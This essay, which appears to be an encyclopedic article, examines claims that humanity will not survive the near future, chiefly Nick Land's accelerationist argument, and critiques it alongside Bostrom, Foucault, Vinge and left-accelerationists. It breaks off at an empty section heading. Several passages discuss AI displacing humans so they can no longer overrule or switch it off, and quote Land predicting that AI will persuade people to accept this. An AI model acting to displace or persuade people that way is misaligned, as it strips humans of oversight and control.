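# Posthuman futures and the claim that humanity will not survive the near future

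## What does it mean to say that humanity will not survive the near future?

A posthuman future is one in which human beings have died out, have become something else through technology, or no longer decide what happens on Earth. Philosophers, computer scientists and literary critics have written about such futures for decades, and some of them expect one within the lifetime of people already born. Of those who expect one, some want to prevent it, others think nobody can, and a few look forward to it.

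The best-known form of the claim is "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future," which the English philosopher Nick Land wrote in *Meltdown* in 1994. The text, full of slogans, invented diseases and street scenes from a ruined Los Angeles, describes markets and machines speeding each other up until they take over the planet. According to Kritik Bakış's *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), Land gave it as a talk at a conference called Virtual Futures, to an audience worn out from the previous night's rave. His reasons for the claim come from his theory of capitalism and do not appear in the sentence itself.

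Land also does not say what happens to the humans, and his text supports several readings. A rising "body count" from a series of world wars suggests that people die, and e-flux quotes him writing of "impending human extinction". But he also describes young people who tinker with their own DNA and whose skins "migrate to machine interfacing", which sounds more like change than death. Elsewhere man is "a problem, drag" for capital to overcome, so people lose their part in running things. The New World's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI* interprets him this way, as foreseeing a world where humans are "not so much subordinate as irrelevant". Some of his anger is also directed at an idea, the "pseudo-universal sedentary identity" that he traces to the Greeks, which people could abandon without dying or changing at all.

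### Four readings

The claim that humanity will not survive can mean four different things. On the extinction reading, no humans are left. On the transformation reading, the descendants of present people survive but are no longer human. On the displacement reading, humans are alive but no longer in charge, because a successor (another being or system, biological or artificial) has taken over their role in deciding the future. On the conceptual reading, people stop using "the human" as a category.

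| Reading | Are humans alive? | Do humans steer events? | What would show the claim false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No | No | Humans are alive after the stated date |
| Transformation | None, or only a remnant; their altered descendants are alive | Their descendants may | After the date, most descendants of present people are still human, by a criterion fixed beforehand |
| Displacement | Yes | No | After the date, humans can still overrule, redirect or switch off whatever makes the large decisions |
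| Conceptual | Yes | As much or as little as before | Science, law and ethics still rest on "the human" as a separate kind; there is no sharp test |

Of these, only extinction has a test that people with opposing views would be sure to accept. Testing a forecast of transformation requires a criterion for being human, and people who agree about every physical fact can disagree about that. Testing a forecast of displacement requires an account of what control is. Humans have never controlled the weather, and it is arguable how far anyone controls the world economy, so anyone who predicts that humans will lose control needs to describe the control they have now.

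The readings also overlap. If every living person chose to be altered and passed whatever limit there is on being human, no humans would be left, even if nobody had died. Someone who forecasts "human extinction" without saying whether any descendants would carry on leaves out most of what the listener wants to know.

### Posthumans and transhumanists

The transformation reading needs a line between the human and the posthuman. One of the most widely used comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. According to Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, a posthuman is a being with at least one posthuman capacity, and a posthuman capacity is a "general central capacity greatly exceeding the maximum attainable by any current human being" without new technology. He lists three such capacities:

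- healthspan, the capacity to stay healthy, active and productive in mind and body;
- cognition, which takes in memory, reasoning and attention, and also the ability to appreciate things like music, humour and mathematics;
- emotion, the capacity to enjoy life and to respond fittingly to situations and to other people.

Bostrom's definition of a posthuman is demanding because it requires a capacity far beyond the best that anyone can reach today. Some people already stay healthy and active until seventy, so a posthuman healthspan would have to be much longer; the posthuman Bostrom imagines has just turned 170. But one such capacity is enough. A woman who lived in perfect health to 170 and was otherwise just like her neighbours would count as posthuman, and hardly anyone would say she was no longer human. So if the world were full of Bostrom's posthumans, humanity might or might not have survived.

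*The Transhumanist FAQ*, on the site What is Transhumanism?, sets a stricter condition, that posthumans exceed our basic capacities so radically that they are "no longer unambiguously human by our current standards". This fits the transformation reading better, but the FAQ doesn't state those standards. The philosopher David Roden uses the term speculative posthumanism for the claim that descendants of current humans could cease to be human through a history of technical alteration. This claim doesn't require greater capacities, and in *The Disconnection Thesis*, Roden (2013) doesn't judge whether such a change would be good.

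Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to exceed present human limits, and that doing so would be good. In *Introduction—The Transhumanist FAQ*, Bostrom (2014) formally defines it as both a movement and a field of study. The movement affirms that people can and should fundamentally improve the human condition through applied reason, above all by technologies that would end ageing and enhance human capacities. The field studies the potential benefits and dangers of such technologies. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom writes that present humanity "need not be the endpoint of evolution", and transhumanists hope to become posthuman. A transhumanist can thus gladly believe that humanity will not survive, if that means it will be transformed, and still dread its extinction.

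### A world run by uploads

Suppose that uploads, which are minds copied from brains and run on computers, control the world. A hundred million biological humans, a little over one per cent of today's population, live on protected land. They farm, marry and quarrel much as before, but have no say in anything outside that land.

The extinction reading is false of this world, since a hundred million people are alive in it. The transformation and displacement readings are harder to judge, because both depend on whether the uploads are human. The uploads remember childhoods and may well think of themselves as people. If they are human, both readings are false, because humans still run the world, though most have moved to new hardware and left a rural minority behind. If they are not, both readings are true, because most of the human line has turned into something else, and the remaining humans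 keep their land only as long as others allow it.

If the uploads were replaced by artificial intelligences that engineers built from scratch, with no human past, few people would call them human, so displacement would hold with little dispute. Transformation would hold only on a broad notion of descent, such as Roden's "wide descent", under which artificial intelligences and synthetic life-forms can be descendants of humanity just as uploads and biological children can. Someone who thinks descent requires birth will say that humanity in this second world has dwindled and lost power but has not turned into anything else.

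The description also leaves out how the number of biological humans fell by some eight billion. Perhaps nearly everyone chose to be scanned. Whether those people are still alive then depends on whether a copy of a person's mind is that person, which philosophers dispute. If the scan destroys the brain, anyone who thinks the copy is not that person will count some eight billion deaths, even though the extinction reading is still strictly false.

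The conceptual reading probably fails here too. Whoever controls entry to the protected land must decide who is human, so the old concept would be in use every day.

### "Man" as a recent idea

The conceptual reading goes back to the French philosopher Michel Foucault. In *The Order of Things*, Foucault (1970) traces the history of the episteme in Europe, his term for the underlying order that makes certain kinds of knowledge possible in a given period. He finds two great breaks in it, one around the middle of the seventeenth century and one at the start of the nineteenth. Between the breaks, scholars of language, living things and wealth all worked by representation, setting out signs in an orderly table that they trusted to match the order of things. After the second break, they stopped trusting the table and looked for hidden workings with a history of their own. They studied the organism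 instead of the classification of species, production instead of exchange, and language as a product of its past.

In Foucault's account, man first entered Western knowledge at this point, around 1800. By "man" he meant the special object of the human sciences and the supposed ground of all the other sciences. He wrote that this figure is "not yet two centuries old" and will disappear when knowledge takes a new form. The book's last lines are more guarded. Foucault would wager that man would vanish "like a face drawn in sand at the edge of the sea" if the arrangements that produced the figure were to crumble. He gives no date and says that the form of any such event is unknown. One can accept his history and still doubt the wager, because an idea that began at a certain time need not end soon.

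Critical posthumanism is a school in the humanities whose members share Foucault's suspicion of "man" and reject the idea that humans are a fixed, separate and superior kind. In *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*, Herbrechter (2026) insists that the school is not concerned with humans being superseded by cyborgs or AI, a topic he assigns to transhumanism. He critiques humanism and its founding question, what it means to be human.

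Donna Haraway, a historian of science, is one of three writers who gave the school much of its material. She used the cyborg, part organism and part machine, as a picture of people as they already are, never clearly separate from animals or machines. Braidotti (2006), in *Posthuman, All Too Human*, places her in a French tradition that starts any theory of the subject from the living body. Braidotti also credits her with retaining ethical and political responsibility, which a critic of "man" might seem to abandon.

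The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles argued in *How We Became Posthuman* that information and embodiment are always entwined. She objected that the roboticist Hans Moravec's dream of downloading a mind into a computer treats information as though it were the whole of thought. On that view, the uploads in the worked example would hardly be the old minds in new containers. More recently, in *The end of being human*, she has called the separation of the human from the artificial an illusion. Bostrom warns in a footnote that her "posthuman" is a completely different concept from his.

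Rosi Braidotti's objection to the idea is more political. In *The Posthuman*, Braidotti (2013) writes that the human of the Enlightenment was a citizen, a rights-holder and an owner of property, and that many people have not counted as fully human by that measure, as some still do not. People excluded by this old idea of the human have less reason to mourn it.

On the conceptual reading, Foucault's wager could come true without anyone dying. Braidotti insists that philosophical anti-humanism differs from misanthropy, and she illustrates the point with a Finnish eighteen-year-old who killed eight people at his school in 2007 after posting a video of himself in a T-shirt that read "Humanity is overrated". She adds that with the population nearing eight billion any talk of extinction "seems downright silly". This argument is weaker, because a large population is no protection against a cause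 that reaches everyone, but it does show how far her subject is from that of the people who forecast extinction.

Critical posthumanists have their own objection to the forecasters. In *Futurecide*, Herbrechter (2025) criticizes treating the technological future as the only possible one. He argues that this reads history backwards, as if everything had always been leading to that future, which he calls "reverse teleology". This is a fair warning about how such claims persuade, but it has less force against a forecast that could turn out wrong on a stated date.

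### A forecast with dates

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity* for a March 1993 symposium that NASA co-sponsored. "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence," he wrote, and "shortly after" that, "the human era will be ended" (Vinge 1993).

A critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been making such predictions for thirty years, and a prediction of "thirty years" can be repeated indefinitely. Vinge therefore added that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence were created "before 2005 or after 2030". He named four ways it might happen: a computer might wake up as a superhuman intelligence, a large network might do so, people might become superhuman through close links with computers, or biologists might improve the human brain. The Singularity,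 his word for the point past which present models of the world no longer work, would follow in perhaps a month or two, or a day or two.

Vinge also described what would happen if his forecast failed. Hardware would improve more slowly from the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work, and the world would have very powerful machines that never woke up. His forecast is a good model for claims about the near future because it includes a dated event, an outer limit, a mechanism, and a description of the world in which it is wrong. The thirty years ended in 2023, and the outer limit has not yet been reached.

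The weak point of Vinge's forecast is the phrase "the human era", because its end could mean several things. Vinge calls the physical extinction of the human race only "one possibility", and perhaps not the most frightening. He more consistently predicts that a superhuman machine would not be our tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. That would be displacement, and Roden likewise reads the forecast as the end of human dominion over the planet. Two of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence involve altering people, so he also allows for transformation.

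Land offered dates too, after a fashion. Just before his famous sentence he lists the thresholds through which history is speeding up: 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010, 2011. The gaps are 256 years, then 128, then 64, and so on down to 1, each half the one before. If the halving goes on, the gaps still to come add up to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{4}+\tfrac{1}{8}+\dots = 1 \text{ year},$$

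and the series closes in on 2012. Taken as a forecast of extinction, the sentence has been false for well over a decade. Whether Land meant it as one is doubtful, since he attaches no event to any of the years. Without the list, though, his sentence has no date at all, and a claim about an undated near future can never come out false, because the near future is always still ahead.

### Three kinds of human-centred goal

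Much of what people plan for depends on human beings existing or mattering. Goals that depend on either can be called human-centred. They come in three kinds, which are easy to confuse because so far they have mostly succeeded or failed together.

Some goals are for people now alive, such as staying well, escaping poverty, and seeing their children grow up. Other goals are for the species, that humans continue to exist, whoever they may be. Still others are for human values to shape the future, whether or not the beings who carry them forward are human.

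If everyone alive today lives a long and happy life but nobody has children, the goals for living people succeed and the species ends. If a catastrophe kills all but ten thousand people and the population later recovers, the species goal succeeds, but this is about the worst thing that could happen to people now alive. If humans survive for a million years as the well-kept pets of a machine that cares about nothing they ever cared about, the species goal succeeds and the goal for human values fails. The reverse happens if artificial successors keep up friendship, music and mathematics after the last human has died.

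Bostrom's two theses about posthumans come close to this division. He argues that it could be very good to be a posthuman and that it could be very good for us to become posthuman, and he points out that a person could accept the first thesis and deny the second. The first is about how good certain lives would be, whoever had them, while the second is about what present people stand to gain. Some transhumanists act on the hope of becoming posthuman themselves by arranging to have their bodies frozen at death, so that they may last until the technology arrives. This goal concerns only people now alive, and it would not require another human being ever to be born.

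Land has none of the three kinds of goal. An essay quoted in Mind Matters (2026) describes his sentence as "something joyous" to him and reports that he has no interest in preserving any human populations. He cares about a kind of knowing that can happen without people.

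## Why did Nick Land conclude that nothing human would survive?

Land's reasons are scattered over more than twenty years of writing. Most of them already appear, very compressed, in *Meltdown*, which is now part of Land's collection *Fanged Noumena*. He restated the economic part in a drier essay of 2014, *Teleoplexy*, which Urbanomic published, and summarised his position in 2017 in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*. None of these is laid out as a list of premises, but put together they give roughly this argument:

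1. Negative feedback holds a system steady, while positive feedback drives it further and further from where it began.
2. Capitalism is a positive feedback circuit in which commerce and industry stimulate each other.
3. As the circuit speeds up, markets start to produce intelligence.
4. The circuit then depends less and less on people, whether as workers, buyers or owners.
5. Governments and other human institutions react too slowly to stop it.
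6. So mankind is the circuit's "temporary host, not its master", and nothing human outlasts the process.

### Feedback and deterritorialization

Land's example of negative feedback is a thermostat, which cuts the heating when a room gets too warm and turns it on when the room gets too cold. In positive feedback, each change causes a further change in the same direction. A merchant's profits pay for better looms, the looms make cheaper cloth, and the cheaper cloth brings in more profit. One formula covers both cases. If a disturbance starts at size $x_0$ and the loop adds a share $g$ of its current size in every round, then after $n$ rounds it has the size

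$$x_n = (1+g)^n\,x_0.$$

With $g=-0.5$, ten rounds shrink the disturbance to a thousandth of what it was. With $g=0.1$, fifty rounds multiply it by about 117.

Land calls the runaway tendency deterritorialization, a term he took from the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), they argue that every society ties people, goods and desires to fixed places and roles, and deterritorialization is the loosening of those ties. Capitalism loosens them on a huge scale. The serf leaves his lord's land and can sell his labour to anyone, and money makes any good exchangeable for any other. Land's whole programme comes from a passage in which Deleuze and Guattari wondered whether the revolutionary path might be to go further with the market and "accelerate the process".

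Land left out half of Deleuze and Guattari's theory, however. Le (2018), in *The Decline of Politics in the Name of Science*, points out that in their account capitalism also restores the ties it loosens, because it can organise production only through families and states. Land had once thought something similar. Robin Mackay and Ray Brassier, who edited *Fanged Noumena* (2011), describe his early picture of capitalism as a compromise, in which trade dissolves old tribal loyalties while the family and the nation-state restore them. By the early 1990s he had dropped the idea that these loyalties are restored. The omission matters for his argument because a system that both loosens ties and restores them is closer to a self-regulating process than a runaway one.

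Even pure positive feedback usually stops by itself. For Land, the most vivid example is the hydrogen bomb, in which a fission explosion sets off a fusion explosion. But that reaction ends within a tiny fraction of a second, when the fuel has burned up or flown apart. Bacteria in a dish multiply until the food runs out. Whether economic growth has a limit of this kind, and whether it comes before or after machines can do without people, are factual questions that we can't answer from the concept of feedback.

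### Capital by definition

Land makes the claim that capitalism is a runaway circuit partly true by definition, although it too looks factual. In the 2017 essay he writes that capital is "nothing beside the abstract accelerative social factor", which would make everything else about it, including wages and private property, inessential. He then argues that anything able to keep society accelerating must be capital, and uses this to dismiss left accelerationism, which hopes to keep the technology and drop the capitalism.

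Land defines capital by its acceleration, so "capital accelerates" cannot be false. If a government abolished markets, handed the economy to a planning office, and technology then advanced twice as fast, the planning office would be capital by his definition. The world's stock exchanges and private firms would stop being capital if they carried on as now but nothing sped up for a century. Because the claim is true by definition, we can learn nothing from it about actual firms and exchanges. Land needs separate evidence that those institutions will keep accelerating.

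His defence is that the line between capitalism and technological acceleration is "wholly artificial", and *Teleoplexy* contains the best argument for this. Land starts from the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, who called production "roundabout" when people put off consumption and use the resources to make tools. A fisherman who spends a week knotting a net goes without a week's fish and catches more afterwards. His saving is an economic act and his net is technology, and neither would exist without the other. Land therefore treats technology and economics as a single process, called technocapital.

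This is a good reason to think investment and invention go together. But it applies to any society that saves, and a planning office can save as well as a merchant can, so it doesn't show that the saving has to be private or for profit.

### Markets that make intelligence

In a 2014 conference talk, *The Teleological Identity of Capitalism and Artificial Intelligence*, Land said that the question in its title had guided him for twenty years. By "teleological identity" he seems to mean that capitalism and AI are heading for the same end. His evidence is that the same ideas keep turning up in both fields. Economists describe how prices coordinate millions of people without a plan, and roboticists combine simple parts and get complicated behaviour that nobody designed. He also sees a parallel between people who want to restrain AI and people who want to regulate markets.

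A resemblance of this sort is weak evidence, since ant colonies also organise themselves and aren't on the way to superintelligence. Land's argument about incentives is stronger, because firms will pay for cheaper thinking if anyone sells it, and investors will fund whoever might. Of all his premises, the one about markets and intelligence has held up best. When he gave his talk in 1994, he owned a green-screen Amstrad computer and was barely connected to the internet. As of 2025, according to Kritik Bakış, building AI accounted for almost forty per cent of American economic growth.

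Land also puts the argument in a stranger form, calling the history of capitalism "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence assembling itself out of human resources. On a sober reading, this means that investors' expectations of profit from AI affect what people build before that AI exists. Land means more than that, although his six-step argument needs only the sober reading. In October 2025, Sobchak asked him in *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'* whether the entities in Land's old writings were allegories. Land replied that they were not metaphors and that "time-traveling AIs from the future" was roughly the idea.

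Land and his colleagues at the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (Ccru), the group he led at Warwick in the 1990s, also used the word "hyperstition" for an element of culture, such as a fiction, that makes itself real. For example, a rumour that a bank is about to fail can cause the failure if depositors hear it and withdraw their money. The bank could have been sound when the rumour started, so the spread of an idea among people who could bring it about does not show that it was true to begin with. Whether predictions of human extinction can also make themselves real is a separate question.

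### Growing without people

The argument is weakest where it moves from "self-amplifying" to "without humans". A self-amplifying loop can still depend on all its parts, just as a fire needs more wood as it grows. The industrial economy grew for two centuries with people in every part of it, and the population grew too. For the loop to run without people, machines would have to replace them as workers, buyers and owners. Land discusses all three roles on a single page of *Meltdown*.

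Land argues that because wages are a cost, firms will replace human activity with machinery wherever they can. Industry first breaks a job into small movements (pedals, levers, then the timed tasks of a production line), which makes it easier to mechanise. The founder of Numerai, a hedge fund whose trades are made by AI, told *The New Yorker* that Land was particularly taken with the fund's chief data officer, who was working flat out to automate his own job. The incentive to automate is real, but it operates task by task, and only where the machine is cheaper. Land's conclusion requires it to cover every task, including mining the metals and repairing the power stations. He assumes that this will happen, without modelling when it might, as economists have done.

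On the question of demand, Land writes of "the sidelining of non-productive consumption". An economy without human customers is possible, even if nobody earns wages to spend. A mine could sell ore to a steelworks, which sells steel to a robot factory, which sells robots to the mine, and the accounts would balance. But somebody would have to want to run such an economy. Böhm-Bawerk's fisherman makes a net because he wants more fish to eat. In Land's circuit, production only serves further production, and whoever owns the mine could stop that at any time by spending the profits on things for themselves.

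Much depends on who the owners are. Land's answer is "the dehumanization of wealth": investors gain from the market only as long as they obey the rule of maximum profit. Compound growth does favor owners who follow this rule. Suppose two owners start with 100 each and earn ten per cent a year. One spends half of each year's return and the other reinvests all of it. After fifty years, the first has about 1,150 and the second about 11,700. Given enough time, owners who reinvest everything hold nearly all the wealth.

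But owners are still people, who can change their minds, leave their wealth to an heir who spends it, or live in a country that votes to tax them. For machines to replace them, the machines would have to acquire legal title, or at least effective control, and Land doesn't explain how they would. Brassier made a similar objection in remarks that Le quotes, arguing that global capitalism still rests on the ordinary psychology of traders, managers, workers and shoppers, who are its "indispensable support system". *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, an article on Land's concept of capital, similarly concludes that he follows real tendencies of capitalism but that its separation from human subjectivity is open to doubt. Land could fairly answer that Brassier was describing capitalism as it is, while he was describing where it is going, but he would still need to support that forecast.

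If machines took over all three roles, people would be displaced, with no work, income or power, but they would still be alive. For extinction, the machines would also have to take the land, energy or food that people live on, or kill them for some other reason. The word "host" does not settle whether this would happen, since some parasites kill their hosts and others live with them for millions of years. Land even writes in *Meltdown* that "Intelligent infections tend their hosts." Spike Art Magazine argues that his scenario has in a sense already arrived, as a slow erosion of human intellect and of protection at work. If so, that is a mild form of displacement and still well short of extinction.

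### The human security system

Land calls the forces that resist acceleration the Human Security System. They include everything that keeps human life in its familiar shape, from governments to the family and the individual's sense of being a single self, and he describes them all as forms of negative feedback. He thinks they are losing because deliberation takes time and acceleration shortens the time available. In 2017 he wrote that public conversation about acceleration begins "just in time to be too late".

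Land's claim is about relative speeds, and he supports it mainly by describing how helpless institutions seem. But some safeguards act quickly. Stock exchanges, for example, halt trading automatically when prices fall too far. Such safeguards have to be set up beforehand, so Land may still be right about dangers that nobody prepared for.

His politics follow from this part of the argument. In *The Dark Enlightenment*, a long 2012 essay that became a founding text of the online movement known as neoreaction, Land complained that democracies are "looting the future". According to Le, Land meant that politicians facing election every few years spend on what voters want now, which leaves less for investment and invention. As a remedy, Land adopted the blogger Curtis Yarvin's proposal that companies own whole countries and compete for residents as customers.

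I don't think the scheme fits the argument, for two reasons. A company funded by its residents' rent needs residents, so the state Land recommends would depend on people in the same way that he says capital will stop depending on them. Also, disenfranchising voters is worthwhile only if they can slow technology down significantly, but an unstoppable process would continue whether or not they could vote. Land seems to have accepted that the process is unstoppable. "You can't command the process, but you can move with it," he told Sobchak. This is consistent, but it leaves very little purpose for his political programme.

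### The quarrel with Kant

The argument so far might worry someone, but it gives no reason to welcome the end of humanity. Vincent Le, an Australian philosopher, finds that reason in Land's hostility to Immanuel Kant. Kant held that the human mind supplies the forms in which anything can appear to us, such as space, time and causality, so we can know things only as they appear and never as they are in themselves. This outraged Land because it turned reality into something that exists for us. He thought philosophy's one rule of taste was to avoid "the vulgarity of anthropomorphism".

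According to Le, Land reasoned that if every thought about the world outside us turns it into an object of human thought, thinking harder won't get us there. Death does lie beyond thought, because it ends it. Land therefore made death his test for a philosophy, asking whether it accepted that reality goes on without the person thinking about it. In the 1990s, a machine far more intelligent than we are seemed to him a way to carry out this critique in practice. It would show that human thought was local and temporary, and might then remove it. Land took the idea of an intelligence explosion from Vinge and the mathematician I. J. Good, who had both meant it as a warning.

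In an essay for the magazine *Aeon*, which appears online as QOSHE's *The no-human future* (2026), Le argues that one motive, a critique of human narcissism, runs through all of Land's changes of side. Around 1988 Land expected a revolution against capitalism to carry out this critique. By 1993 he had decided that capitalism would do it better. Le's 2025 book, *Unknown Lands*, traces this motive back through Land's early readings of Schopenhauer, Nietzsche, Freud and Bataille. Le wrote most of the book in 2017 and 2018, according to Hurst's *Land Down Under* (2026), so it isn't a product of Land's recent fame.

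Verso Books' *On Nick Land* disputes this kind of reading. It rejects the idea that Land's later positions were there from the start, and compares a writer's career to a garden of forking paths. The two views could both be true, since Land may have had the same target throughout but could have chosen a weapon other than capitalism. Mark Fisher, who was also in the Ccru, ended up arguing that technology should serve a fairer society.

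Whichever is right, the motive is not evidence for the prediction. If Kant did make human beings too important, then reality doesn't revolve around us, but that would be equally true if we lasted another ten million years. Brassier draws the same lesson about human insignificance as Land without relying on capitalism or the near future. He gets it from astronomy, because the sun will one day die and thought on Earth will have ended. So only the economic argument supports what is distinctive in Land's sentence.

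Brassier also doubts that Land's position is consistent. In a 2010 talk quoted by Le, he asks how Land can tell us that reality is a destructive process, and that capitalism embodies it, after cutting thought off from reality. According to Brassier, Land avoids this problem by turning from truth to practice and judging a theory by whether it intensifies the process. But practice requires people with aims, and someone who promotes capitalism to bring about an inhuman future helps capitalists get rich in the meantime.

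### Speed, novelty and control

Alex Williams, who wrote the 2013 left-accelerationist manifesto with Nick Srnicek, objects on more practical grounds that speed within capitalism is not progress towards anything new. In e-flux he described Land's "hypnotizing belief that capitalist speed alone" could bring about a technological singularity. A phone company can release a new model every year for twenty years and still be selling phones. If the rules of profit and property stay fixed, people only move faster within them. Land's prediction depends on those rules eventually giving way, because the world he predicts has no human owners.

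Land has two answers to Williams. In the 2017 essay he writes that capital revolutionises itself more thoroughly than any outside revolution could, since all it ever does is destroy its own earlier forms. In 2025 he gave up the word "progress", which Williams objects to. "The acceleration isn't progress," he told Sobchak. "It's a kind of entropy with speed attached." He can concede this because he never promised that things would get better. His argument does need something new to appear, namely machine intelligence, and on this point I think events have supported him more than Williams. Profit-seeking firms are producing AI, which is hard to describe as another model of phone. But they have produced it under the old rules of property, so that part of Williams's objection still stands.

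Benjamin Noys coined the term "accelerationism" as a criticism. In *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, a preface to the new edition of his book on the subject, Noys (2025) writes that the movement merely inverted the left's fear of technology. He argues that accelerationists treated technology as a mythic force rather than a social reality, and so lost sight of who controls it. This suggests that Land's account neglects ownership. If companies and governments own the machines, then the people who lose their place are losing it to other people, which is an old kind of political problem with some old remedies.

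Land's general reply to critics is that they've come too late and are part of what they criticise. "The process is not to be critiqued," he wrote in 2017. "The process is the critique." When people say that something must be done, accelerationism in its colder forms "tends to laugh". This reply assumes that nobody is in control, which Noys disputes, and it works equally well against any objection, good or bad. TripleAmpersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025) criticises positions built to be immune to reasons, and that criticism is fair to make of Land's reply.

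Compact's *The Dialectic of Dark Enlightenment* argues against the idea that history has a goal. It considers a prophecy of extinction "far too optimistic" because such a prophecy gives history a goal that justifies everything on the way. It contrasts this with Freud's death drive, which keeps missing its final point. I wouldn't rely much on Freud here, but the objection is sound without him. Positive feedback drives a process in one direction without setting an end point. Land acknowledges this when he writes that the circuit "grows in order to grow", but he still predicts where it will end up.

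### What Land says now

Land has not taken any of it back. He told Sobchak that even cautious people were now talking about artificial general intelligence by around 2027, which "would have sounded insane not long ago". Asked whether he was optimistic or pessimistic, he said those were emotional categories that didn't apply.

He also has readers who work on the technology. The investor Marc Andreessen has called him his "favorite philosopher", though the effective accelerationists Andreessen sides with expect technocapital to serve people. Kritik Bakış describes a party for Land, attended by about a hundred people, at a mansion in San Francisco. It was his first public appearance in the United States since 2016. Land was delighted by what he had seen in the city and spoke of "holy, holy, holy capitalism". On stage, Yarvin speculated that people might live by selling their organs once machines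 had all the jobs, and Land replied that "our new robot overlords do not need human organs". Many of the young listeners who gathered around Land afterwards said they worked for AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

In the same conversation he agreed with Yarvin that nobody knows where things are going, and added that "muddling through is the world that we are now living in". That is hard to reconcile with a runaway process whose end he has been announcing since 1994. Later the musician Grimes asked him whether machines could be directed towards human ends or would simply eat the universe. He repeated his old account, in which commerce and technology drive each other on with human desire as their vessel, and predicted that AI "will persuade you that technology eating the universe is more beautiful". In this version people come to accept the outcome, but Land did not say what would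 happen to them afterwards.

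## Do other accelerationists want humans to survive?

Most other accelerationists want humans to survive, though several would be content with descendants whom nobody today would recognise as human, and a few have no preference. In their 2014 anthology *#ACCELERATE#*, Mackay and Avanessian define accelerationism as the insistence that the only radical response to capitalism is to speed up its uprooting tendencies. People who accept some version of this view disagree about what is speeding up, whether anyone can steer it, and whether human survival matters.

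### Left-accelerationism

Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams see human survival as a reason to accelerate. Their *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics* (Critical Legal Thinking, 2013) begins with climate breakdown and its threat to "the present global human population". They argue that capitalism can't deal with such threats, partly because it holds technology back, as companies fight over patents and release slightly better gadgets. John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that people would come to work three hours a day, but work has instead spread into the rest of life.

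Srnicek and Williams therefore want to accelerate technology by removing it from capitalist control. They would keep the existing systems of production, finance and logistics and run them for common ends. Unlike Land, they want people to direct the process, using economic models and computer networks. One of their examples is Cybersyn, a Chilean project of the early 1970s that combined computers, economic modelling and a democratic platform. They admit that it failed and blame the political and technical limits of the time. A military coup ended it in 1973, so its failure doesn't show that such planning is impossible, but the project was too short-lived to be good evidence that such planning would work.

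The manifesto is vaguer about who would steer. It defines democracy by its goal, "collective self-mastery", rather than by voting or discussion, and allows for secrecy and exclusion. A small group could claim to pursue collective self-mastery on behalf of millions who never agreed to the plan. Galloway calls accelerationism paternalistic in *Brometheanism*, and this part of the manifesto supports his criticism.

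Srnicek and Williams would accept human transformation if people chose it together. They want to revive the old dream of expanding beyond the earth and "our immediate bodily forms", and they call the future they hope for "properly alien". But displacing humans would defeat their goal of self-mastery, since people would no longer decide anything.

### Rationalist inhumanism

The Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani praised the manifesto and went further, arguing that anyone who takes being human seriously has an obligation to revise what being human means. Negarestani (2014), in *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part I*, starts by distinguishing sentience, the ability to sense things and respond to them, which other animals share, from sapience, the ability to give reasons and ask for them. A trained parrot can say "red" whenever it sees something red. A child who calls a ball red also knows that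 it can't be green all over, and she will take the word back if someone shows her that the lamp was tinted. For Negarestani, being human in the sense that matters means having sapience.

He then argues that a commitment includes its consequences, even those that nobody foresaw. If a doctor commits herself to treating patients by the evidence and then finds that her favourite remedy does nothing, she has to give it up, or her commitment was empty. Likewise, someone who commits to humanity, and accepts that humanity consists in reasoning, must follow reason where it leads. We can judge whether reasoning has gone wrong only by reasoning, so we can't limit it beforehand by appealing to what humans have always been.

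*The Labor of the Inhuman, Part II* (Negarestani, 2014) takes up Foucault's image of a face drawn in sand and washed away by the sea, with reason as the sea. Reason replaces each portrait of the human with one that has fewer fixed features, until one may ask whether the word "human" is still useful. Negarestani adds that the agent doing this work is not "necessarily biological", and he expects the automation of reasoning to be part of it. Apparently, a society of only reasoning machines could honour the commitment to humanity.

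This conclusion depends on equating humanity with reason. Newborn babies and people with advanced dementia can't give reasons, yet hardly anyone who wants to save humanity means to leave them out. A mother who wants her children to live is committed to those children and has no obligation to accept reasoning machines in their place. Even if Negarestani is right about the concept, revising what we mean by "human" is different from replacing the humans. He himself insists that inhumanism opposes any view that degrades humanity. In *The Inhuman (shortened version)*, Negarestani (2022) rejects both anti-humanism and the belief in a fixed human essence. He also mentions that he now has objections to the piece but leaves them for another occasion.

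Ray Brassier defends a related view in *Prometheanism and its Critics*, an essay in Mackay and Avanessian's anthology. Prometheanism is the claim that we have no reason to assume a fixed limit to how far we can transform ourselves and our world. Brassier's main opponent is the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who follows Hannah Arendt in thinking that human life depends on a fragile balance between what people make and what they receive, such as birth and death. Dupuy tells the story of a golem, an artificial man, who asks his maker to destroy him because he has brought disorder into creation.

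Brassier asks why disorder should be bad in itself, and where the balance lies. Ivan Illich, whom Dupuy cites, held that birth, suffering and death are permanent features of human life that we must accept. But medicine has already ended much suffering that once looked inevitable, and nobody can say how much of the rest we are supposed to accept. Brassier concludes that the balance is a religious idea, since the world can have a plan for us to upset only if someone made it.

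Dupuy's better argument is that the more we understand ourselves as mechanisms, the less we can rely on human purposes in deciding what to become. If an engineer can adjust love and ambition, it's hard to see what should guide the adjustments. Brassier answers that reasoning is governed by rules, which can arise within nature and still bind us. This is a fair reply to the fear that science abolishes purposes, but it doesn't supply any. The absence of a fixed limit doesn't determine which changes to make, and a Promethean could refuse a particular change because it would be bad for people. Brassier writes that some savageries are better than others and that we must tell them apart, but he offers no method for doing so.

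### Unconditional accelerationism

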